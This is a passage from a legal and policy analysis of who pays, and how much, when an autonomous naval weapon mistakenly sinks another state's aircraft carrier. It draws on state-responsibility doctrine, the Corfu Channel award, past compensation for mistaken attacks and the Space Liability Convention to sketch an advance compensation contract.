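The rival's own responsibility depends on what it could foresee. Few lawyers would call poisoning data a use of force in itself. But if the rival could foresee that this would lead to a missile attack, there is a good argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against the neighbour. Otherwise it has probably only interfered unlawfully in the affairs of the state it hacked. Article 18 holds a state responsible when it coerces another into a wrongful act, but it does not fit well here because the owner never knew that anyone was coercing it. Deeks thinks the rival has in effect hijacked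 the weapon.

The neighbour will be tempted to shoot back, but has no need to if it believes the owner's account, so Deeks wants the owner to make contact immediately and perhaps offer access to forensic evidence. In the strait example, B itself might have been the intruder. If its agents had altered the library of ship noises to try to blind A's vehicle, they would have contributed to the loss of their own carrier, and under Article 39 a court would take that into account when deciding what A owed.

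The third case involves no deaths. State A's underwater vehicles find State B's just outside A's territorial sea and move closer to examine them with active sonar. B's vehicles jam the sonar, as their developers trained them to do. A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's vehicles treat any shot in their direction as an attack and sink A's vehicles.

Deeks finds it hard to say which state's machines used force unlawfully. The United States does not regard warning shots as a use of force, although firing them in response to something as unthreatening as jamming may be unreasonable. Firing back in international waters may be reasonable self-defence. She finds it easier to criticise both governments' earlier conduct. So many states now operate underwater vehicles that each government should have foreseen such an encounter and tested for it. She suggests that in 2015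 such an encounter might have been rare enough to excuse them.

### Force majeure and payment without a breach

If the court rejects A's claim of a reasonable mistake, A can still plead force majeure. Article 23 allows this excuse when an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made it materially impossible to comply with the obligation. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had assumed the risk of it.

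Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, examines these conditions and concludes that the plea should never succeed for an autonomous weapon. She argues that malfunctions are foreseeable because they have already happened. In 2007, for example, a semi-autonomous weapon killed and wounded several South African soldiers. She also argues that the weapon is not beyond the state's control, since the state chose to deploy it. She accepts that a state might meet the requirement of impossibility if hackers took over its weapon and the state could not regain control. But she thinks the plea would still fail, because a state that deploys such weapons assumes the risk of malfunction and hacking.

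Part of this argument is too broad, because if expert discussion were enough to make a danger foreseeable, states could hardly ever plead force majeure. Albader's point about assumed risk is also partly a proposal for new law. She draws a comparison with the treaty on damage from space objects, under which the launching state must pay for harm on the ground or to aircraft in flight, regardless of fault. Governments accepted that rule by treaty, and they have not signed a similar one for autonomous weapons.

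Her conclusion is still right for A, but for a simpler reason. A could have avoided attacking the carrier by keeping the vehicle in port or requiring a person to approve each attack, so compliance was not impossible. Pacholska allows more room for the excuse, noting that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but not a failure in design. If a corroded switch had released the torpedoes, A would have a case. But the vehicle fired because its software classed an aircraft launch as an attack, which looks much more like a failure in design.

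A 1906 incident also counts against A. Men at firing practice on a French warship accidentally killed an American aboard a passing American ship, and France paid reparation because its crew had been negligent. The International Law Commission cites the case to explain that the excuse does not cover neglect, even when the injury is an accident. The excuse may still apply when an aircraft in distress accidentally releases its bombs, provided that nobody could have prevented the distress.

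B could also invoke Article 26, which rules out every excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which no state may depart. Albader counts the basic principles of the law of armed conflict among these norms, but they would not help B because they do not protect a carrier from attack. Lawyers generally include the ban on aggression too, though it is doubtful whether an accidental sinking amounts to aggression.

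Article 27(b) leaves open whether a state must compensate for material loss even when it has a valid excuse. Deeks suggests that A might therefore have to pay for a reasonable error, though she acknowledges that this is disputed. However, Article 27 concerns the excuses that the commission listed, and mistake is not among them. If a reasonable mistake means that there was no breach, there is nothing to excuse and Article 27 may not apply.

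| What the court finds | Breach by A? | What A owes B |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake is no defence, or was unreasonable | Yes | Full reparation |
| The mistake was reasonable and is a defence | No | Probably nothing, though it may pay ex gratia |
| Force majeure | Yes, but excused | Possibly compensation for material loss |
| The states were already at war | Not of the law of armed conflict | Nothing under that law |

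Two governments that agree on every fact could therefore differ by the full price of a carrier, depending on how they read Article 51.

Reisman's *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* cites an international court's ruling that full reparation has to undo the effects of the breach as completely as it can. Under Article 30, a responsible state must also stop any continuing breach and, where appropriate, give assurances that it won't happen again. These steps could be more urgent for B than money while A's other vehicles are still on patrol with the same software.

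### War torts

Crootof's 2016 proposal would avoid much of this argument about care and excuses. *War Torts* distinguishes a crime, which usually requires guilt, from a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured party can claim compensation. It defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a state is responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty of a war crime. When an autonomous weapon causes such a violation, the state would be strictly liable. It could reduce its liability only by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

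Her main reason is that a victim will find it nearly impossible to prove who was careless, because many people design, build, program and deploy such a weapon and its behaviour is partly unpredictable. Strict liability also gives states a reason to consider how often they use the weapons, because each additional patrol adds to what a navy can expect to pay. Under a negligence rule, a navy that has taken reasonable care pays nothing, however many patrols it sends out.

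Governments have shown little interest in such schemes. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. She hopes that states object more to moral blame than to paying. Her example is Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles, in which Germany accepted responsibility for the losses of the First World War. Germans resented it as a "war guilt clause", although it could be read as little more than an agreement to pay damages. If she is right, A might find it easier to admit to a tort than to an unlawful use of force.

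Strict liability could also lead a navy to send crewed submarines instead of autonomous weapons, even if the crews made more mistakes. If the rule applied only to autonomous weapons, the navy would not have to pay when a crew's error was reasonable.

Crootof's 2016 proposal still requires a violation of the law of armed conflict. Pacholska thinks it defensible that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is not a violation, and if so, there is no war tort for which to hold the state liable. Crootof's 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, avoids this problem by requiring states to pay for harm to civilians in armed conflict whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. In *Implementing War Torts* (2023), she considers which institution could hear the claims, from an international tribunal or claims commission to national courts. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards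 Compensation for Civilians*, propose instead that states compensate any civilian harmed by their military operations, under a plan modelled on an American programme from the Second World War era that covers civilian contractors.

B's carrier falls largely outside all these proposals. The 2016 version depends on a violation of the law of armed conflict, and sinking an enemy warship is not one. The later proposals are for civilians, so even if they applied in peacetime, they would cover only the few who might be among the dead, such as visiting technicians, and not the crew or the ship. They are meant to help people who have no part in the fighting and currently bear the harm from it alone, whereas a navy accepts the risk of losing ships in war.

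But B's sailors were on an ordinary peacetime passage and had not accepted that risk. Crootof's reasons for strict liability also do not depend on who was aboard. B would find it just as hard to prove who had been careless with the software, and only A could have made the vehicle safer or kept it in port.

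## Fixing the compensation and getting it paid

If A accepts a legal duty to pay for the carrier, or offers to pay without accepting one, the two governments still have to agree on a sum. Under Article 36 of the International Law Commission's articles, compensation covers damage that can be valued in money. B can calculate the value of the ship and its aircraft, its payments to the injured and the families of the dead, and the cost of salvaging the wreck and cleaning up after it. B will find it much harder to value the years its navy has one fewer carrier, because there is no market for hiring one.

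The closest precedent for pricing a lost warship dates from 1949, and the state that lost the case took almost 47 years to pay.

### The Corfu Channel case

A moored contact mine is about the simplest triggered weapon there is. It explodes when a hull touches it, whoever owns the hull.

On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed through the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Albanian coastal guns had fired towards two British cruisers there in May, and Britain wanted to see whether Albania would now let its ships pass. The destroyer Saumarez hit a mine, and the destroyer Volage hit another while towing her. The explosions killed 44 sailors and left the Saumarez beyond repair. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and found 22 more mines.

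The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. In April 1949 it held Albania responsible anyway, because nobody could have laid a minefield so close to the Albanian coast without Albania knowing, and Albania had warned no one. The court also found that the British minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty, but awarded Albania no money for it. B could rely on the finding against Albania if the carrier had sunk in A's waters and A denied owning the vehicle.

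Albania refused to take part in the next stage, arguing that its agreement with Britain allowed the judges to decide whether it owed compensation, but not how much. The judges disagreed. Because nobody was there to challenge Britain's figures, they asked two Dutch naval experts to check them. The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) includes the experts' report and their answers to the judges' questions.

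The experts used two methods to estimate what a destroyer like the Saumarez would have cost to build in 1946. They scaled down the cost of a slightly larger ship, and separately added up the costs of the hull, engines, weapons and other equipment. The results, £751,750 and £737,470, differed by about 2%. They took the lower figure, which they considered more accurate, and added £2,000 for insurance. They then adjusted for the ship's age and for what the navy could still use.

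| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New destroyer of the same type, at 1946 prices | £739,470 |
| Less 3% for three years of service | −£22,190 |
| Plus stores lost with the ship | +£23,300 |
| Less equipment fit for reuse | −£20,000 |
| Less scrap | −£3,800 |
| Loss | £716,780 |

The deduction for age came from a scale on which a destroyer lasts fifteen years. It loses no value in the first year, 1% in the second and 2% in the third, but 10% a year towards the end, when its weapons are out of date.

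The court adopted the same principle, calling replacement cost at the time of the loss "the true measure of compensation". It awarded only £700,087 for the Saumarez because Britain had claimed no more. It also accepted the British claims of £93,812 for the damage to the Volage and £50,048 for the dead and injured, for a total of £843,947.

Compensation for the casualties made up only about 6% of the total. The judges reimbursed what Britain had spent on pensions, grants, medical treatment and administration, and did not try to value the lives lost. Britain received nothing for the time its navy spent without the two ships, or for rising prices. One of the experts told the judges that warships cost about 30% more to build in 1946 than in 1943, and roughly 50% to 60% more by 1949. A replacement ordered on the day of the judgment would therefore have cost about 15% to 23% more than at the 1946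 prices used in the award.

Albania did not pay. Britain's only leverage was gold that had belonged to Albania's national bank and that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943. The United States, Britain and France controlled the gold after the war, and Britain would not let Albania have it while the judgment was unpaid. In 1992, after the fall of Albania's communist government, the two countries agreed that Albania would pay $2 million and Britain would release about 1.5 tonnes of gold. They carried out the agreement in October 1996, fifty years after the explosions. The award had been worth about $2.4 million in December 1949, so after allowing for American inflation, Britain received roughly an eighth of its original value.

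### An estimate for the carrier

B can apply the same method, starting from the current cost of a replacement rather than the $13 billion the US Navy spent on USS Gerald R. Ford. Janes, citing the Pentagon's 2027 budget documents, reports that a sister ship, Doris Miller, will cost about $15.2 billion. The US Navy bought that ship in a two-ship deal, so a carrier bought on its own could cost more.

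American carriers serve for about fifty years, not fifteen. If B stretches the Dutch experts' scale to match, it takes 3% off the price of a ten-year-old carrier and 38% off the price of a thirty-year-old one. A might propose an equal deduction every year, which would take off 20% and 60%. For a ten-year-old ship, the two deductions differ by about $2.6 billion.

The estimates for B's other losses are rougher. If 70 aircraft went down with the ship, B would lose another $5.6 billion, assuming they cost an average of $80 million each. Fewer may have been lost, since aircraft already in the air might have landed ashore. For the deaths, B could start from what Iraq paid for each sailor killed aboard USS Stark, about $738,000 in 1989 or $2 million at today's prices. For the wounded, Israel's payments to the men injured aboard USS Liberty averaged about $21,000 in 1969, or roughly $190,000 today.

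The cost of salvage depends on the depth and on whether the ship had nuclear reactors. Removing the cruise ship Costa Concordia from shallow water cost more than $1 billion, and in 2025 the US Navy agreed to pay about $537 million to have a retired nuclear-powered aircraft carrier dismantled while it was still afloat. B could also claim for radioactive pollution, as Canada did after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 crashed on its territory in 1978.

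| Item | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ship, ten years old | $15.2 billion less 3% | $14.7 billion |
| Aircraft | 70 at $80 million | $5.6 billion |
| Deaths | 3,000 at $2 million | $6.0 billion |
| Injuries | 1,000 at $190,000 | $0.2 billion |
| Salvage and pollution | A guess | $1.5 billion |
| Total | | $28.0 billion |

The death payments are the easiest item for A to dispute. Iran has offered $150,000 for each person killed on a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. At that rate, the death payments would fall from $6 billion to $450 million, and the total would fall to about $22 billion.

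None of this covers the military advantage B loses until it has a new ship. Replacing the ship could take a long time, even for a country with a working shipyard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Ford (CVN-78) Class Aircraft Carrier Program* (2025), the next carriers the US Navy plans to order are due in 2040 and 2043.

B could try to value each year without the carrier by what the ship had been costing it annually. At 4% interest, a $15.2 billion carrier that lasts fifty years costs about $0.6 billion a year in interest and $0.3 billion in wear, or nearly $13 billion over fourteen years. But if A paid for the ship immediately, B would earn that interest itself and would have no ship to wear out, so adding the $13 billion would mostly count the same loss twice. A's money would not replace the carrier's value to B beyond its cost, and that value depends on events. B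 might hardly notice the gap if peace lasted until the new ship arrived, but if it lost a war because it lacked a carrier, the loss would far exceed any figure in the table.

### USS Stark

Two cases from the late 1980s most closely resemble a mistaken attack in the strait. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate on patrol in the Persian Gulf. *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019) reports that they killed 37 sailors and wounded 21.

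Iraq called its attack on the Stark an accident and soon promised to pay. The two countries investigated together but disagreed about where the ship had been. According to the Pentagon's report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1987), the pilot "felt assured" that his target was inside a war zone declared by Iran. The Americans were convinced that the ship had been 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone, while the Iraqis placed it 20 to 25 miles further east, inside it. The two countries still reached a settlement because Washington accepted that Iraq had not meant to hit an American ship.

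American officials prepared separate claims for the dead, the wounded and the ship. In April 1988 they asked for $800,000 for each bereaved family, or $29.6 million in all, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported. Almost a year later Iraq had still not paid, so the State Department's legal adviser led a delegation to Baghdad. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq to Pay $27.1 Million to 37 Stark Victims’ Kin*, the Iraqi foreign minister told the Americans that Saddam Hussein had decided on $27.3 million, about 92% of the claim. The delegation had little chance to negotiate and accepted the offer. By the second anniversary of the attack, the families had received Iraq's payment, the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Anniversary of Stark Attack Marked* reported.

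The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ask $75 Million for Stark Attack* gave an early estimate of $40.9 million for repairing the ship. By the time of the deal, the claim for the ship had risen to $82.9 million and Iraq had not discussed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraq Agrees to Pay US Families for USS Stark Casualties*. The claim for the wounded took far longer to settle than the one for the dead. It remained open until 2011, when a later Iraqi government set up a $400 million fund for several groups of American victims of Saddam Hussein's regime, according to an encyclopedia article, *USS Stark incident*. The 1989 payment covered about 24% of the combined claims for the deaths and the ship.

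### Iran Air Flight 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. President Reagan soon offered the families ex gratia payments, but his officials had to find a legal source for the money.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989) explains why it was difficult to find money to pay. The Pentagon's ordinary funds for settling claims did not cover combat, and the State Department's covered only its own activities. The navy could settle some maritime claims before a lawsuit, but only for up to $1 million and only if American courts had jurisdiction. That left the Judgment Fund, a standing fund for court judgments that the government could also use to settle actual or imminent lawsuits. Iran had sued in the International Court of Justice two months before the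 opinion, which made the fund available and so made it easier for the United States to pay, though it denied that it had a legal duty to do so. A might have a similar problem, since few governments set aside money to pay compensation for sinking a friendly or neutral ship.

Iran first complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization but was dissatisfied with its response, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. Iran's lawsuit lasted from May 1989 until February 1996, when the two governments settled and withdrew it.

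Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranians killed on the airliner. Each family received $300,000 if the victim had earned a wage and $150,000 otherwise. A document of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996), which hears disputes dating from Iran's 1979 revolution, shows that the full sum also included balances from old bank accounts. Reports that the United States paid Iran $131.8 million for the airliner are therefore wrong, because more than half of that sum was for other claims.

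The agreement includes the United States' earlier expression of "deep regret" but contains no admission of liability. It states that the settlement is not a legal precedent, and it names no sum for the aircraft, although Iran gave up all its claims. Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* reports the State Department's announcement that no American money would go to Iran's government. That was easier to arrange when the money was for passengers' families than it would be after the sinking of a carrier, because the main loser would be the government that owned the ship.

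### Six payments compared

Four other attacks led to similar payments. After the Dogger Bank inquiry of 1905, for example, Russia paid Britain about £65,000 in compensation for the fishermen and their boats.

On 12 December 1937, Japanese naval aircraft sank the American gunboat Panay and three oil company tankers on the Yangtze River. Japan said its pilots had not recognised the ship, but many people doubted this because the Panay displayed American flags. Two days later, Japan apologised and promised to pay for all losses. The United States sent a bill for $2,214,007.36 in March 1938, and Japan paid it in full in April.

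Israel was slower to pay after its aircraft and torpedo boats attacked USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, on 8 June 1967. It apologised at once and said its forces had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one, which many survivors have never believed. It paid $3.3 million to the families of the dead in 1968 and $3.6 million to the wounded in 1969. The claim for the ship itself was not settled until December 1980, when Israel agreed to pay $6 million. With interest, the American claim had by then grown to about $17 million.

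During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 and killed three journalists. The officials who chose the target had been looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. China did not accept this explanation, but by the end of July the United States had agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. In December it agreed to pay $28 million for the building, and China agreed to pay about $2.9 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic missions.

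| Attack | Deaths | Payment | Delay | What the payer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904 | 2 | About £65,000 | About 5 months | The inquiry's report |
| USS Panay, 1937 | 2 sailors and several civilians | $2.2 million | 4 months | Responsibility for what it called a mistake |
| USS Liberty, 1967 | 34 | $12.9 million | 1 to 2 years for people, 13 for the ship | A mistaken attack, with an apology |
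| USS Stark, 1987 | 37 | $27.3 million, for the deaths only | 2 years | An accident, with a promise to pay |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | $61.8 million, for 248 victims | 7½ years | Regret, but no liability |
| Chinese embassy, 1999 | 3 | $32.5 million | 3 months for people, 7 for the building (to agreement) | A mistake, with an apology; payments to victims were voluntary |

### Two airliners since 2020

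On 8 January 2020, Iran's air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian forces were on alert for an American attack. Iran denied involvement for three days and then admitted that a missile unit had misidentified the airliner.

Iran still denies that it broke international law. In December 2020 its cabinet set aside $150,000 for the family of each victim, and Ukraine replied that the two sides should negotiate the amount, according to Reuters' *Iran allocates $150,000 for families of victims of Ukraine plane crash* (2020). The offer totals $26.4 million for all 176 victims. Iran's embassy in Kyiv said that some relatives have taken the money, according to Ukrinform's *Iran begins paying compensation to families of those killed*.

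In June 2021, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain asked Iran for a public apology, a full account of what happened, the victims' belongings and assurances that it had reviewed its air defences, as well as money, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada’s response to Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 tragedy*. They declared talks futile in January 2022, sued Iran in the International Court of Justice in 2023 and brought another case before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 2024.

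Iran blames the four states for the failure of the talks. In its application, published as the International Court of Justice's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), it complains that they insisted on an admission of breach before they would negotiate. The aviation council rejected Iran's objections in March 2025 by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Brazil dissented because it thought demanding an admission was hard to reconcile with genuine negotiation. Iran appealed to the court, and the four states filed their answer on 27 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). Canada expects the cases to take several more years.

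Meanwhile, families have sued in national courts. An Ontario court ruled in 2021 that the attack was intentional and an act of terrorism, and later awarded several families C$107 million, according to PS752 Justice's *Chronology of Justice*, a timeline by the victims' relatives. Iran took no part in the case. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the findings of a Canadian government team, which examined the evidence and found nothing to suggest that Iran had planned the attack. A court that hears only one side can easily treat a mistake as a crime, and B's courts could do the same to A.

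Russia and Azerbaijan settled much faster. On 25 December 2024 Russian air defences hit an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger jet as it approached Grozny. The jet crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia at first refused to take responsibility, and relations worsened sharply, according to OC Media's *Russia agrees to pay compensation for Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. President Putin apologised in October 2025.

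On 15 April 2026 the two governments announced that they had settled the matter, including compensation. Azerbaijan's *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) attributes the crash to "the unintended operation of an air defense system". This wording gives a cause without blaming anyone, and A would probably like similar wording for its vehicle. The governments did not disclose the terms of payment, as Meduza's *Russia and Azerbaijan say they have settled all issues* (2026) notes. Azerbaijan also dropped its demand that Russia punish those involved, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*. The official investigation in Kazakhstan was still under way when they settled.

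### When states pay

In all six cases in the table, the injured state had decided not to go to war before it received any money, so the payments themselves cannot have produced the restraint. The United States accepted Japan's apology within two weeks of the sinking of the Panay and sent the bill three months later. It also accepted Iraq's explanation long before Iraq paid.

Japan and Iraq both promised payment early, which might have helped prevent retaliation. But the injured governments also had other reasons to hold back. Few Americans wanted a war in Asia in 1937, and in 1987 Washington was more worried about Iran than about Iraq. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks after losing its airliner because it was exhausted by eight years of war. It is not certain that Iran did hold back, since some investigators suspected it of ordering the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in December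 1988 in revenge, though a Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the attack.

Good relations seem to speed up payment. Japan wanted to keep trading with the United States, Iraq wanted American support against Iran, and Russia and Azerbaijan referred to their "allied relations" when they settled. Albania and Britain had no diplomatic relations for most of the time the Corfu award was unpaid, and the United States and Iran had none at all. A and B are rivals, which suggests a long wait. The Belgrade settlement is the best evidence against this pattern, because the United States and China settled within months despite deep distrust, though both wanted a trade deal that year.

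A state can pay compensation without admitting liability. The United States described its offer over the Iranian airliner and its payments to the victims in Belgrade as voluntary. Japan accepted responsibility for the Panay and paid fastest, but it was also the most anxious to end the matter. In the two recent airliner cases, Azerbaijan settled after dropping one of its demands, while the four states suing Iran have kept theirs and are still in court. Those states may have good reason to hold out, since an apology and a full account may matter more to the families than money.

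States have paid for people more readily than for ships. This should worry B most, because the carrier and its aircraft make up almost three-quarters of the estimated bill. Iraq paid 92% of the claim for the Stark's dead but would not discuss the damage to the ship. Israel paid for the Liberty's casualties within two years but took thirteen years to pay for the ship, and then paid only about a third of the final claim. The American settlement with Iran set aside nothing for the airliner. Only Japan paid promptly and in full for a lost warship, the Panay, which was a small river gunboat.

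The payments in the table were also far smaller than B's $28 billion bill. The largest single payment, $61.8 million for the Iranian families, would be about $130 million at today's prices, and B's bill is more than 200 times that. A government can find $130 million without noticeably burdening its taxpayers, but it would have to defend $28 billion in public, as a payment to a rival that might spend it on weapons.

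These cases are also a selected sample, because the table includes only cases in which someone paid. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, and refused to compensate anyone. North Korea has paid nothing for the Cheonan. A few cases outside the table, however, fit the pattern. In 2001 a Ukrainian missile fired in an exercise missed its target drone and hit a Russian airliner over the Black Sea, killing 78 people. Ukraine later agreed to pay about $200,000 for each victim without admitting liability.

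A fair test of whether compensation helps keep the peace would have to cover all mistaken attacks, including those that led to fighting. Attacks that led to fighting rarely produce a settlement that historians can count. The loss of the Maine produced none because Spain and the United States went to war first.

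## Writing a compensation contract before an accident

Rival governments would find it easier to agree on compensation terms in peacetime, when neither knows whose weapon will make the mistake, than after a weapon has sunk an aircraft carrier and both know which of them will have to pay. Agreeing in advance works best between states with similar fleets. A navy with hundreds of armed uncrewed vehicles and no carriers can expect to pay more than it collects, so its lawyers would press for narrow definitions and low sums.

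Rival powers have signed a similar agreement before, to deal with falling satellites, and it makes a useful first draft.

### The Space Liability Convention

The 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, or Space Liability Convention, makes states pay for damage that their satellites and rockets cause. According to Li's *Autonomizing Outer Space* (2025), the United States and the Soviet Union did most of the negotiating, though Soviet diplomats worked through Hungary to avoid dealing with the Americans directly. The talks lasted almost a decade. By November 2024, 100 states had ratified the treaty, including the United States, Russia and China.

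The treaty has two standards of liability. A state is "absolutely liable" for damage its space objects cause on the surface of the earth or to aircraft in flight, so the victim has to show only that the object caused the damage. A state whose object damages another state's satellite in space pays only if it was at fault. The difference makes sense because people on the ground have not chosen to live under satellites, whereas anyone who launches one accepts some risk of collision. Li notes that many legal scholars criticise the fault rule because the treaty sets no standard of care for judging fault.

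The strict rule covers government property and makes no exception for military equipment. If one of A's spy satellites fell on B's carrier and destroyed it, A would owe B the value of the ship, with no upper limit, however careful A's engineers had been. Governments could accept this because a falling satellite is very unlikely to hit a ship, but they may be more reluctant to do so for a vehicle that carries torpedoes.

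A state that suffers damage generally has a year to present its claim through diplomats. If the two sides have not settled a year later, either can demand a Claims Commission, with one member from each side and a chair they choose together. Neither side can block the commission by refusing to take part, because the UN Secretary-General can appoint the chair, who can then decide alone. If every step took as long as the treaty normally allows, the award would come two and a half years after the claim.

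The award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound by it. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. This is a serious weakness, but the Soviet Union generally rejected compulsory arbitration and might not have signed anything stronger.

### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. It scattered radioactive debris over 124,000 square kilometres, according to *COSMOS 954*, a Canadian government page. The Soviet Union had given Canada no warning. That day the Soviet ambassador offered to send specialists, but Canadian officials replied that they urgently needed answers about the satellite.

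According to Canada's statement of claim, reprinted in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Moscow supplied some information in March and more useful details on 31 May, four months after the crash, and search teams worked until October. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, suggest that Moscow may have suspected Canada of using the search to learn how the satellite was built, but they found no evidence that intelligence work accounted for a substantial part of the costs Canada claimed.

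The operation cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs such as the wages of staff it would have paid anyway. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989) attributes the smaller claim to a strict reading of the treaty, which aims to restore victims to the position they would have been in without the damage. Canada presented the claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the first anniversary of the crash. Negotiations began about a year later, and in April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement".

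Canada therefore received about 50% of its claim and 21% of its costs, more than three years after the crash. The strict rule helped, because Canada did not have to prove carelessness and Soviet officials admitted the debris was theirs. But the treaty did not fix the amount, and the two governments never set up a Claims Commission to decide it. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* attributes the low figure partly to earlier lump-sum settlements and partly to politics.

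Li reports that, as of November 2024, this was the only formal claim made under the treaty. It involved no deaths and a small sum, so it is weak evidence of how a state would behave if it owed billions. But it suggests that A and B should agree on prices as well as on who pays.

### Which weapons, places and accidents to cover

*Autonomous Weapons, War Crimes, and Accountability* (Lee, 2024) proposes a treaty on autonomous weapons with a liability clause modelled on space law. Lee wants the treaty to begin with a firm definition, because courts cannot apply a rule until they know what it covers. But if the contract covered only autonomous weapons, A could claim that an operator had been steering the vehicle when it fired, and B could not easily disprove this.

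A and B could avoid that dispute by covering every armed uncrewed vessel and aircraft, whatever mode it was in. A would then have to pay for its operators' mistakes too. *War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability* (Fuzaylova, 2019) similarly proposes a limited form of strict liability for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The contract could also cover crewed ships, so that A could not escape liability by sending a crewed submarine instead, but each addition makes the contract harder to agree on.

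The location of an attack matters because it affects who has accepted the risk. B has a strong case for strict liability in an international strait, but a weaker one if it sends a warship into a firing range that A has announced and closed to shipping. The contract could exclude such areas, but it should require them to be small and temporary. Otherwise, A could close the whole strait and owe nothing.

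The contract should preferably make A pay no matter what caused the vehicle to fire, even if it was a hacker. If the contract covered only accidents, defined as attacks that A's government did not order, B could collect only after someone had established A's intentions, which may take years or prove impossible. After paying for a hacker's attack, A could try to recover the money from the hacker's government. B would keep its right to treat a deliberate attack as an act of war, so paying compensation would not entitle A to sink a carrier.

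### Fault and proof

Under strict liability, B would not have to prove that A was careless using evidence that A holds. The drawback is that a careful navy pays as much per accident as a careless one, though it should have fewer accidents.

When two uncrewed vehicles damage each other, each state could bear its own loss. Companies in the offshore oil industry often agree to do this to save the cost of working out who was to blame. The arrangement could also suit navies in these cases, because the sums are small, nobody has died, and both sides accepted the risk when they put the vehicles in the water.

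B would still have to prove its loss and show that the weapon was A's. Space law is again a useful precedent, because states register the objects they launch. A and B could each give a neutral state a sealed list of their vehicles, with serial numbers and recordings of their motors. The neutral state would open the lists only after an attack. If A's list leaked, it would help B hunt the vehicles, so A might agree to list only parts that B could recover from a wreck.

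A should have to prove any defence. Under the Space Liability Convention, a state pays less to the extent that it proves the victim caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. A could use such a clause if B's agents had tampered with the vehicle's software. The treaty denies this defence to a state whose own activities broke international law, including the UN Charter. A and B should leave out that exception, because it would revive the dispute over whether a mistaken attack is an unlawful use of force.

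### Prices and a cap

The drafters can list fixed sums or have a panel assess the loss afterwards. The Space Liability Convention has the loss assessed afterwards, which is fairer when nobody can predict the damage. But there are only a few types of warship, and A and B could agree on a price for each in advance. With fixed sums, B also wouldn't have to reveal what was aboard. The sums would need to rise with shipbuilding costs, or they would cover less of the cost of a ship each year.

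A flat price is simple but doesn't vary with the carrier's age. On the Dutch experts' scale from the Corfu Channel case, a thirty-year-old carrier with its aircraft would be worth about $15 billion, so a flat $20 billion would overpay B by $5 billion. A sliding scale would correct this but take longer to negotiate.

The Space Liability Convention does not cap compensation, but A's parliament is unlikely to approve unlimited liability to a rival. With a cap, A knows the most it can owe for an accident, and B bears any loss above that amount. The contract also has to define what counts as one accident. If ten vehicles share a software fault and attack three ships on the same afternoon, A will call it one accident and B will call it three. The contract could treat all attacks within 72 hours that have the same cause as one accident. B should then ask for a higher cap, because a single cap might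 have to cover several attacks.

### Finding the facts on time

A Claims Commission under the Space Liability Convention would start work far too late for B, which needs to know within days whether the vehicle was A's. The treaty also gives neither side a right to inspect the other's records. A and B could instead appoint a small panel of engineers from neutral states when they sign the contract. The engineers could then train with both navies' data formats and get security clearances before any accident.

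The panel's members would need the vehicle's logs, its software and the carrier's recordings. Each state could let them examine this material in a secure room on its territory and publish their conclusions without the data. A would still risk a panel member spying for B. A might prefer to show them only the records from the few hours before the attack, but these might not reveal tampering or an earlier change to the target profile.

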